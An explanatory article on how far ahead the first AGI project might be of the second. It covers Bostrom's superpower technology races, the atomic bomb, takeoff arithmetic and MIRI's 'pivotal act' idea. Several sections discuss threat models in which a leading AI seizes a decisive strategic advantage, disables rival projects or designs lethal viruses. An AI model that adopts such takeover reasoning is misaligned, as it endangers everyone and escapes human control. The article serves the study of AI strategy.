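# Expected lead time between the first and second AGI projects

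## What a lead between AGI projects means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that reasons about as well as a human across subjects in general. If one project builds such a system, others will probably follow. The lead time is the calendar time between the first project reaching AGI and the second. Writers on AI strategy estimated this interval long before anyone was close to building an AGI. *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom, 2014) took a few months to a few years as typical of comparable races. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reached similar estimates by a different method.

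The lead matters because it gives the first project time to work before a second project also has AGI. In *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser*, MIRI (2017) argued that humanity needs a stable period in which to work out what kind of future is worth having. That period can't begin until somebody ends the "acute risk period", the years in which an AGI might cause a catastrophe. Ending it would take some powerful new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get one soon enough was to use an early AGI for a small number of engineering tasks. Building that AGI safely would take time, so a careful project would need a large enough lead over the others to do the safety work. Without that lead, it would have to do less safety work or let a less careful project finish first.

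Bostrom instead asked whether the arrival of superintelligent machines would leave the world with one dominant power or several. A big enough gap between the leading project and the next would leave one. Bostrom treats the lead as a source of power over everyone else, whereas MIRI treats it as time to spend on safety, so a lead that is ample for one purpose can be useless for the other.

### The terms

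Definitions of "AGI" also differ. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay in defence of the MIRI view, defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, though evolution never selected for either. Its concern is AGI that can do science and engineering. Bostrom uses a "human baseline", the intellectual capability of a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids of a developed country in 2014. That is a lower bar, since a representative adult doesn't do category theory.

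A project is any group working towards AGI under one direction, such as a company, a state laboratory or an alliance of several. The frontrunner is the project that is ahead, and the follower is the nearest one behind it. Projects can be hard to count because the people who build a system may not be the people who control it. Bostrom gives the example of the Manhattan Project, where the scientists and engineers who made the bomb answered to the US military, which answered to the government. If a government took over the two leading AI companies on its territory, an engineer might still count two projects, while a foreign ministry would count one.

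Takeoff is the transition from the human baseline to what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These boundaries are loose, and when Bostrom discusses competition between projects, he extends "fast" to weeks and starts "slow" at "many years". He thought a slow takeoff improbable but did not exclude it. Katja Grace (2014) disagreed in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book. She laid out the argument for a quicker takeoff step by step and concluded that it did not hold.

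A lead might give a project what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. It might also let the project establish what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny, an AI, or a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves. A project with a decisive strategic advantage would not necessarily establish a singleton. Bostrom notes that the United States may have held a decisive military advantage between its first atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet one in 1949, but it did not use the bomb to impose a world order.

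"Pivotal act" is MIRI's term. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately demanding, and curing cancer would not qualify because the danger from AGI would be just as great the day after. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the entry dates from 2015, but the term spread quickly only after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021, and most people picked it up from context. A narrower sense bears on lead times. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), MIRI's best-known researcher, uses the term for a large task, done with an early AGI, that stops other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. (An AGI is unaligned if its makers have not managed to give it aims that humanity can survive.) His usual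 example is an AGI that burns all the GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He offers this as a rough gauge of the power required and says he does not advocate it.

### The lead, the takeoff and the time needed

Arguments about AGI races often confuse three lengths of time, though knowing one is not enough to work out the others. The lead is the time by which one project is ahead of another. The duration of takeoff is the time a single project's system takes to get from human level to far beyond it. The third is the time the frontrunner needs to use its lead, which covers making the system safe enough to rely on and carrying out whatever act is supposed to end the danger.

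Suppose the frontrunner reaches human-level AI on 1 January and the follower on 1 July, a lead of six months. If takeoff lasts a week, the frontrunner has a strong superintelligence by 8 January, and its lead amounts to a monopoly because no other project has even a human-level system for almost half a year. If takeoff lasts five years, only a tenth of the frontrunner's takeoff has passed when the follower reaches human level. Both projects then keep improving for the next four and a half years, one six months behind the other, and the lead may be no more than a commercial head start. The value of the lead at any point depends on how much a system improves in six months, as well as on the length of the lead.

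The example assumes that the frontrunner lets its system improve as fast as it can, but MIRI's plan requires the frontrunner to hold its system back. In a September 2021 chat that MIRI later published, Yudkowsky described an AGI that its owners could make more capable by adding computing power, but that for a long time they could not make much more capable without killing everyone. A careful frontrunner would use up its lead while it held the system back to work on safety.

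If takeoff lasts one week and the safety work takes five months, the frontrunner starts its takeoff on 1 June and finishes on 8 June, about three weeks before the follower reaches human level. If the safety work takes seven months and the follower does not wait, the follower has a superintelligence by 8 July, when the frontrunner is still three weeks from starting. A fast takeoff therefore makes a lead very valuable to a project that spends none of it on safety. For a careful project, a small planning error can lose it the race, because a two-month difference in the length of the safety work determines which project reaches superintelligence first. In a slow takeoff, a project that falls a few weeks behind has not lost everything, but the frontrunner is never clearly far enough ahead to act on its advantage.

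One participant in the 2021 chat argued that the nearest competitor is at most N years behind, with N less than two, and that building an aligned AGI takes longer than N years, even for a project that could already build an unaligned one. The participant concluded that a competitor with no interest in safety eventually builds the unaligned one. The plan works only if the lead is longer than the safety work and the act combined. The lead and the time needed for alignment require separate evidence, because the lead depends on research, secrecy and money, while alignment is a technical problem that nobody has solved.

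A pessimist can argue from the second of those questions alone. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does roughly this. It argues that AI researchers are so far from knowing how to make a superintelligence safe that it does not matter who wins the race. If that is right, a lead of three years is no more useful than a lead of three months, and there is no need to estimate its length. The early plans assumed that the safety work, though hard, might fit into a lead of realistic length.

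### Ahead at what

A lead is measured by when each project reaches some threshold. Writers have used at least three thresholds, including human-level AI, where Bostrom's takeoff begins, and AI able to automate AI research. The latter threshold is close to what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from its makers or the outside world.

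The crossover is harder to reach than it may sound. In Grace's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, so they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A product can therefore help its makers for years without driving its own development. The crossover could also come before the human baseline. A commenter on Grace's summary pointed out that the first program good at improving algorithms need not be an AI that can do anything in the physical world. A project might then automate much of its research while its system remained below human level in other ways.

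The third threshold is the capability to destroy the world, which Yudkowsky writes that five other actors will have two years after the leading actor does. This point is later and more dangerous than the human baseline. A six-month lead at human level could grow or shrink by the time the same two projects reach Yudkowsky's threshold, depending on whether one has sped up, stalled or had its code stolen. Bostrom's figures and Yudkowsky's therefore measure intervals between different events, even when they seem to agree.

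### Ahead of whom

The nearest rival matters most to Bostrom's question of whether one project can dominate, but a project further back may matter more for survival. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky imagined DeepMind building AGI first and somebody else getting it a year later. If the second group were Anthropic, he could see it also declining to turn up its system's power. But in two years or so the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing the code from one another. He feared that even if the first three groups held back, a fourth would not. In this scenario the lead over the nearest rival is a year, but the time available for a pivotal act is longer because it depends on the lead over the nearest careless rival. Theft can shorten both leads to the time it takes to copy the files.

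The two-year figure in *AGI Ruin* is for the fifth follower and gives little information about when the first would arrive. If five followers arrived at even intervals over two years, the first would be about five months behind the leader, but the claim is also consistent with a gap of only weeks.

A careless rival may deploy a risky AI system before it catches up with the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) mathematically models states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned to limit its risks. When the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the technology unless it draws level with the leader. In highly adversarial competition, this restraint can fail. The important date is then when a rival becomes willing to deploy, which may come before it is as capable as the leader.

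Finally, the leading project's rival may be the rest of the world combined. In a guest note to Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a small group with better technology usually does research more slowly than the rest of the world, so the world catches up. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world, which he called conceivable but unlikely. A commenter replied that the team need not match the whole economy, since it could aim at something smaller, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what it needed. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize an economically dominant firm's assets than that the firm would take theirs and get away with it. He granted that a very fast change in capability could bring a decisive strategic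 advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, so the dispute again depends on the speed of takeoff. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo reports often hearing a similar objection, that coalitions will form to offset the frontrunner's advantage.

### Where the estimates come from

Bostrom based his range of months to years on a table of six technology races between the superpowers. Yudkowsky's figures, mostly from 2021 and 2022, run from three months to three years and are one expert's judgement of how fast AI research and stolen code would spread. Other sources include theoretical arguments about takeoff, formal models of racing, and year-by-year scenarios. More recently, public tests of competing AI systems have made it possible to measure gaps between developers directly.

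These kinds of evidence do not all concern the same quantity. A historical race shows the lead at a clear event, such as a bomb test, but does not show how long an AI takeoff would last. A theory of takeoff can help estimate how much advantage a given lead would provide, but not how long the lead will be. Measuring today's developers gives the most direct evidence on leads, but it may not identify a single day when the follower has caught up. Bostrom had already noticed that large software projects are released in instalments and that competing products' capabilities are often hard to compare.

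## Historical races: how far behind the second country was

Bostrom based his range of a few months to a few years on twentieth-century weapons and space programmes, whose successes can usually be dated. Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* lists the years in which ten countries first acquired six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union considered important for military reasons or prestige. For each technology, Bostrom estimated the gap in months between the first and second countries. He found that the gaps were longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

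His list of countries gives only years, so the months in the table below for the first four technologies come from the well-documented dates of the tests and flights. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) here means one with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, and a multiple-warhead missile (MIRV) can send each warhead to a different target.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Bostrom's gap | Gap if another event counts |
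|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 49 months | – |
| Fusion bomb | US, November 1952 | USSR, November 1955 | 36 months | 9 months, to the Soviet test of August 1953 |
| Satellite launch | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months | – |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | 1 month | 10 months, to the first American in orbit |
| ICBM, deployed | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 months | 15 months between full-range tests, with the USSR first |
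| MIRV | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 months | – |

Bostrom's figures for the first four rows match the dates to within a month, but he acknowledges in a note that such gaps are often somewhat arbitrary, because they depend on which capabilities one treats as equivalent. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with fusion reactions nine months after the Americans, but most of its energy came from fission, so Bostrom measured to a later test. Alan Shepard made a suborbital flight 23 days after Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, but no American reached orbit until the following February. For missiles, the choice of event changes which country came first. Bostrom used deployment, which puts the United States ahead. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) dates the first successful ICBM test to August 1957, and that missile was the Soviet R-7. The American Atlas did not fly its full range until November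 1958.

The six gaps average about 26 months, but none is close to that length. Three are four months or less, and the other three are three years or more. The short gaps all come from rocket races, which overlap because the R-7 also launched the first satellite and, in modified form, Gagarin. Because of this overlap, and because the same two countries competed each time, the six races amount to fewer than six independent observations. They suggest that a rival follows within months if it has a comparable machine nearly ready, and takes years if most of the development remains.

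Countries other than the superpowers took much longer. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964 and India in 1974, so the fifth follower arrived 29 years after the United States. In 2003, China became the third country to send a human into space. Yudkowsky expects AI to have five followers within two years, which is much faster than followers arrived in these races.

### What shortens a lag and what lengthens it

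Lags used to be far longer. China kept a monopoly on silk for over two thousand years, punishing anyone who revealed the technique or exported silkworms with death. Japan learned the secret around AD 300 and Byzantium in 522. Europeans took more than a thousand years to master porcelain. Bostrom thinks the gaps have narrowed because knowledge now spreads faster, and commercial products show the same trend. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured the time between commercial launch and the arrival of competitors for 46 major product innovations. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986. The later figure is close to Bostrom's range, although entering a market is easier than matching the leader's product.

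Bostrom argues that diffusion, the spread of a technology beyond its first users, helps followers catch up with the leader. Followers can spy, read what the leader publishes, or learn from the leader's success that the technology is possible. Fear of falling behind also makes them try harder. But the effect of diffusion does not always grow with the lead. A distant follower may lack the technology needed to use the leader's latest advances. A leader far enough ahead might also stop its own leaks or sabotage its rivals.

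Bostrom thought AI could make a project's secrets easier or harder to keep. Rivals can hire or bribe a human organisation's disgruntled employees, while the parts of an AI system need not have interests of their own, so an AI might keep its secrets better than the company that built it. But an early AI is software, which a thief could send over a network or carry away on a memory stick.

He also thought that some lag would remain unless the projects coordinated, because some projects will have better staff or better luck. If the leader's approach works and the rival's does not, the rival may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. A commenter on Grace's 2014 summary of the chapter doubted this, arguing that a government with access to the leader's code could run it. Another replied that the rival might be slow to accept that its own technology would lose, and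 might not have the computers the code was written for.

Adding competitors shortens the lead less than one might expect. In a note, Bostrom supposes that the projects' finishing times follow a normal distribution. If the times are also independent and have a standard deviation of two years, the expected gap between first and second is about 27 months with two projects, 16 with five, 13 with ten, and almost nine with a hundred. Bostrom thought that a single technological goal seldom attracts more than a handful of serious competitors. The calculation probably overstates the gap, because projects that copy one another do not finish at independent times.

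### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the best-documented race in the table. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls it something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one. They began with much the same physics. The discovery of nuclear fission became public in January 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret, but a French team published on it that spring, and by the end of April Germany had a secret project.

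The American effort then spent three years under a badly run committee with little money, whose head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. The United States committed seriously in September 1942, and over the next three years it spent more than a hundred times as much as in the previous three. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people and used 0.4% of national income. It tested a bomb in July 1945.

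The Soviet Union also had an official project from 1939, but it lost priority when Germany invaded in 1941. When work picked up in 1943, the project had about 20 scientists. Its intelligence was extremely good. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the British research at about the time American scientists first saw it. In 1943 Soviet scientists learned from spies that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium, a second route to a bomb. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, handed over a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. One Soviet estimate put the total intelligence material at 10,000 typewritten pages.

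According to Ord, common estimates are that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Without it, the lag behind the United States might have been five or six years. The Soviet Union had the detailed design three months after the American test but still needed almost four more years to test its own bomb.

Much of that time went on materials and factories. By the end of the war, the Americans and British controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. In 1943 the Soviet Union had only a couple of tonnes of the roughly 50 tonnes of uranium needed for a graphite reactor. Uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year, according to the head of the Soviet project. In the American project, about two-thirds of the money went on building facilities and only 8% on scientific work.

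Knowing that a bomb was possible also mattered. Ord compares the decision to fund a bomb to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. A government that does not know the price may spend a fortune and get no weapon, so it hesitates. Soviet leaders expanded their project in 1942, and again immediately after Hiroshima had shown that the money would produce a weapon. Attempts at secrecy sometimes revealed information too. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals, and realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb. In August 1945 the US government published an official account of the project, then deleted a sentence about a reactor problem from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

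The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. If full Soviet commitment dates from Hiroshima, the Soviet Union started in earnest 35 months after the United States and then took 48 months to reach a test, compared with 34 for the Americans. Most of the lead therefore came from the late start, and the other 14 months came from slower development. A rival that began at the same time might have been only about a year behind.

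Ord uses the spying to warn about AI. Despite wartime secrecy, key ideas leaked from the American and British projects roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. If an AI project's secrets leaked at that rate, its rivals would be just behind it, leaving almost no time for safety work. Ord's argument is convincing about ideas, but in Ord's own example the ideas arrived years before the bomb did. The warning applies in full only if a second AGI project needs nothing as scarce as uranium or as slow to build as a reactor. A group that copied a finished AI system would skip most of that work, provided it had enough computers to run the copy.

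### Why the monopoly did not become domination

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who wanted something like this.

Others wanted to put the bomb under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a period from 1944 to 1951 when people seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive or extreme. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to bring the Soviet Union in before anyone used the weapon. Ord writes that Roosevelt was persuaded and Churchill refused outright. In 1946 the American government proposed the Baruch Plan. A United Nations agency would have controlled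 uranium mining and nuclear technology, the United States would have given up its monopoly, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

Bostrom gives several reasons why the Americans did not try to take by force what they could not get by negotiation. Trying to conquer the world by nuclear war would have done almost unthinkable human and moral harm. States also tend not to risk everything they have for a chance at much more. Leaders know that upheavals often turn out differently from what the people who started them promised, and a group that seizes power has to worry that some of its members will then seize it from the rest.

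It is harder to say whether force would have worked, and Bostrom leaves the question open. In the comments on Grace's 2014 summary, one commenter thought that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and made more before the Soviet Union recovered. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The bombers would also have had to get past a good air force. A third commenter thought it would have been very hard to keep control afterwards. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) is also sceptical, arguing that the gap in capabilities was too small.

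Sceptics are probably right that the United States could not have subdued the Soviet Union in the first year or two of its nuclear monopoly. By Ord's figures, at the end of the war it was making enough uranium for one Hiroshima-type bomb every two months. Its plutonium plants supplied material for more bombs, but the arsenal was still small for that task.

American superiority also outlasted the monopoly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an advantage in numbers and capability through the 1940s and 1950s, much of which disappeared starting in the early 1960s. The lead in usable weapons was therefore closer to 15 years than to four.

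Bostrom thinks an AI leader might behave differently. A country with enough superiority would lose less by using it, and he imagines one that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone. If a superintelligent AI held the advantage, it might also lack the caution and internal rivalries that restrain governments. American restraint is therefore weak evidence about what an AGI project would do, but better evidence that a four-year monopoly on a devastating weapon does not automatically bring control of the world.

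Technological gaps have sometimes led to conquest. Commenters on Grace's summary mentioned Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards, though disease and many local allies helped them. The technological gaps in those wars, however, were far larger than any in Bostrom's table. Wheeled vehicles, for instance, appeared in Europe and Mesopotamia around 3500 BC and reached the Americas only after Columbus, about five thousand years later.

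### How much six races can show

Bostrom's table is biased towards short gaps for two reasons. First, it includes only races that both superpowers finished. It omits the race to land people on the Moon, which the United States did in 1969 and the Soviet Union tried to do but never did. Second, both governments cared about the technologies in the table and funded them, and a follower with less interest or less money would have taken longer.

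Countries can also misjudge whether they have a rival. *Are you really in a race?* points out that the scientists who urged the United States to build a bomb feared a German one, although Germany had decided against a comparable effort. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s, in which the Soviet Union was supposedly far ahead, did not exist either. A frontrunner may therefore badly misjudge its lead and hurry for no reason.

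Most of today's leading AI developers are companies, and their projects need less new physical infrastructure than building a bomb. Bostrom suggests mathematical inventions as a closer parallel. Academics published two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. The lead was several years even though nobody had to build a factory. Secrecy must explain much of it, since the academics did not know there was anything to catch up with. An AI company that sells its product cannot keep it secret in that way.

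Evidence on ordinary companies suggests that a lead is useful but falls far short of giving the leader control. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* compares pioneers with later entrants in 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods. A longer lead gave the pioneer a larger advantage in market share, but the second entrant had eliminated that advantage after more than two decades.

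Bostrom's range is still useful as a rough scale despite these objections. In the races that both superpowers finished, the second was never more than about five years behind, and sometimes only weeks. Six cases are not enough to predict where in that range the gap for AGI would fall, or to guarantee that a second project would follow at all.

### Jumps ahead of the trend

A lag in months does not show how large the leader's advantage is during those months. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, collected evidence on the related question of how often a technology leaps far ahead of its previous trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) measures each leap in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose a quantity has been growing by two units a year and stands at 600. If it reaches 800 five years later, a hundred years of progress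 have happened in five, and the discontinuity is 95 years. The group called a discontinuity substantial if it exceeded ten years, large if it exceeded a hundred, and robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. These came from 63 events, only ten of which produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. The researchers had picked trends they thought likely to jump, so that share is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies (24%).

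Two technologies in Bostrom's table, nuclear weapons and the ICBM, are among the ten events. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which AI Impacts counts as roughly 7,000 years of progress. The ICBM cut the time needed to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, or roughly 500 years of progress. Yet the second country had nuclear weapons four years after the first, and ICBMs about 15 months after. Such large jumps made the leads far more valuable, but the leads still lasted no longer than usual.

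A long lead can also be worthless. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s and another of the ten events, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace writes that apparently nobody built a larger one for forty years. But the ship never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. Discontinuities were much more common in product features, such as an object's size, than in other measures. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7.

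The study included two measures of AI, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. Grace acknowledges that two trends are too few to support strong conclusions. Grace also noticed that 15 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If this quick observation holds up, a project that makes a sudden leap may also be entering a period of faster progress.

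### Technologies that nobody won

Being first has mattered much less for most technologies, which are neither weapons nor prestige projects. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that Edison, Ford and Gates got rich from electricity, cars and computers, but none of them ruled the world, and their countries gained no lasting hold over others. All developed countries now have all three technologies. Alexander allows for a few wartime exceptions, such as the atomic bomb and perhaps British radar.

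Alexander argues that nuclear weapons are a misleading model for AI because a country either has them or does not. A rival without a stealth bomber, by contrast, still has aircraft that are only slightly worse. Alexander thinks AI is usually more like the bomber, so a country two years behind would have slightly worse AI rather than none. The exception is a fast takeoff, which he was sceptical of because computing power often limits AI progress. He adds that anyone who does expect one should worry more about alignment than about winning, since there would be no time to correct a system that changed so quickly.

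The examples are good evidence against the idea that an inventor or a company will take over the world. They are less convincing about whole countries, and Kokotajlo uses the Industrial Revolution to argue for the opposite conclusion. A two-year gap is harmless in cars, which improve slowly, but it may not be harmless in a technology that improves faster.

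## Theory: when a lead of months leaves only one project in the race

Bostrom argued that the effect of a lead depends on how long takeoff lasts. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins, because lags between serious competitors are usually months long. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none will be far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest. If it lasts months or years, it is about as long as the lag, and Bostrom wrote that either outcome could easily happen.

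Bostrom then added a step that improves the frontrunner's chances in the middle case. Even if two projects are in takeoff at the same time, one can finish well ahead of the other if progress starts slowly and then speeds up. Suppose takeoff lasts a year and the frontrunner has a six-month lead. The first nine months take its AI from the human baseline to the crossover, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and the last three take it to strong superintelligence. The frontrunner finishes in month 12. The follower, which started in month 6, doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom thought this would give the frontrunner a decisive strategic advantage and the chance to disable the competing projects. He compared the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the leader passes the top and starts downhill.

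The example works only if progress speeds up after the crossover. In *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, the preceding chapter of his book, Bostrom defines the rate of improvement as optimization power (the skilled effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to that effort). After the crossover, every gain in the system's ability adds to the effort, so the system grows exponentially even if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster still if recalcitrance falls as the system improves. In one of his illustrations, a system that had been doubling its capability every 18 months doubles it again 7.5 months after the crossover, and is a thousand times as capable after about 18 months.

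A follower exactly six months behind on that curve would still look competitive at first. When the frontrunner reached the crossover, it would be about 1.3 times as capable as the follower. A year later it would be 2.3 times as capable, and five months after that nearly eight times. Bostrom meant the curve as an illustration, not a forecast, and no real system could follow it to the end, because the equation reaches infinity at 18 months.

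### What a fixed lead is worth

The calculation is simpler under exponential growth. If capability doubles every *d* months, the frontrunner's capability at time *t* is proportional to 2^(*t*/*d*). A follower on the same curve but *L* months behind has capability proportional to 2^((*t* − *L*)/*d*). The ratio is 2^(*L*/*d*), so the frontrunner's advantage depends only on the number of doublings in its lead.

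| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 years | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 256 times |
| 2 weeks | 90 times | about 8,000 times | over 10^15 times |

The world economy now doubles roughly every fifteen years. The economist Robin Hanson, whose views *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes, expects that it may begin to double every few months or faster some time in the next few centuries. At today's rate, a six-month lead amounts to about 2% growth, which is one reason being first with an ordinary technology so rarely brings power over other countries. If the economy doubled every three months, the same lead would amount to a fourfold increase.

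The largest number in the table is not a serious prediction, because it requires 52 consecutive doublings and growth would almost certainly hit some limit first. Once takeoff is shorter than the lead, the frontrunner's advantage is the distance from human level to wherever growth stops, and a longer lead only lets it hold that advantage for longer.

The formula also assumes that the lead stays the same in calendar time, which is doubtful, and that the doubling time is constant. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through what happens if the doubling time changes. Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date, although Bostrom's illustrative curve does reach it. Growth to infinity requires the generation time, which is the time an AI takes to produce its successor and put it to work, to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each generation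 takes at least some fixed time, capability can still rise very steeply, but it never becomes infinite.

The time between model generations particularly affects short leads. Training runs can currently take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If a generation lasts three months, a follower six months behind lacks two generations of improvement. A follower one month behind would be one generation behind for one month in every three and have an equally good system for the other two. Developers can also improve a model between training runs, which would make progress more gradual, and more efficient training would shorten each generation.

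### From capability to power

A project four times as capable as its rival is not necessarily four times as powerful. The difference in power depends first on what "capable" means. Ord notes that in recent models of self-improvement, it often means how efficiently an AI uses computing power, because intelligence is so hard to measure. A fourfold advantage in efficiency lets the frontrunner run four times as many equally able AI workers on the same number of chips, but a rival with four times as many chips could run just as many workers. A difference in the quality of thought might matter much more, since some problems can't be solved by any number of mediocre engineers, but nobody has a good way to include that difference in the formula.

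The need for physical work also limits how quickly a leading project could take over. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 essay on Bostrom's book, argues that even an AI that became superintelligent very quickly could not take over the world equally quickly. It would need new technology, which requires experiments on real materials that faster thinking would not speed up. It would also need computers, power supplies, raw materials and factories, which take years to build, and it would need permits until it was strong enough to defy governments. In a well-known scenario of Yudkowsky's, an AI emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory, gets proteins back by post, and has molecular machines a few days later. The essay's comments include the author's reply that a parcel of protein is far too little to fight the world's armies with.

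Another commenter thought self-replicating machines could get round this. If they doubled every 100 seconds, they could turn a parcel into a million nuclear missiles in about two hours, using uranium from the sea. A third calculated that a single bomb would require cubic kilometres of seawater. The second commenter conceded this but suggested that the AI could design lethal viruses instead. Viruses are the better argument for a quick takeover, because they copy themselves and need no factory. An AI that only aimed to destroy its rivals would therefore face fewer physical obstacles than one that aimed to run the world afterwards.

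The same formula can describe industry, with a different doubling time. If an AI's software doubles in ability every two weeks but its factories double their output once a year, a six-month lead makes its software about 8,000 times as capable as its rival's but its industrial output only 1.4 times as large. The frontrunner might immediately dominate in computer intrusion or persuasion, which depend mostly on software, while having about as many tanks as its rival.

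Even a very large advantage may not belong to one actor. Grace pointed out in her reading group that AI could become far more valuable than all human labour while many owners controlled the copies. If the frontrunner sells its system, customers get much of the benefit. Grace doubted that a project would find it hard to choose between selling and hoarding, since one would probably be obviously better. She observed that a lone inventor of writing could have mistaken it for a route to personal power, but probably should not have kept it secret.

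### Whether the frontrunner would use its advantage

Bostrom doubted that the caution which held back the United States during its nuclear monopoly would hold back an AI. People rarely stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion. Both bets break even on average, but a second fortune is worth less than the first. An AI might instead value resources in proportion to their quantity, in which case it would take either bet as soon as the odds got slightly better.

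People also follow rules that forbid some actions whatever the benefit, or settle for an outcome that is good enough. Bostrom adds that they often act out a social role instead of trying to maximize any single goal. A superintelligence might also be less uncertain about what would happen if it seized power.

A single AI with one set of goals also wouldn't have to fear being overthrown by its own side. To show how that fear restrains people, Bostrom imagines a hundred conspirators who could take over the world together. If sixty of them took over without the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen. Each of the hundred can foresee this, and so has a reason to uphold the existing rules.

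Bostrom accepts in a note that the problem may return if a group of people controls the AI, though by then they might have new ways of making binding promises to one another. This exception is large, because a company whose AI does what it is told still has a board, employees and a government above it, and any of them may object to conquering the world. Bostrom's argument applies most clearly to an AI that acts on its own goals, in which case the people who built it have not won the race in any sense they would care about. Those goals would not have to be selfish, though. One commenter in the reading group remarked that an AI that only wanted to prevent murder and torture would also find it useful to stay in control.

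### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Hanson objects that the frontrunner has to beat everyone else, not just its nearest follower. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted by Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, Hanson says that a local takeoff would require a small team to find a set of innovations that quickly made its AI better at innovating, or at stealing, than the entire rest of the world. Meanwhile the rest of the world, with AIs of its own, would be innovating and guarding against theft.

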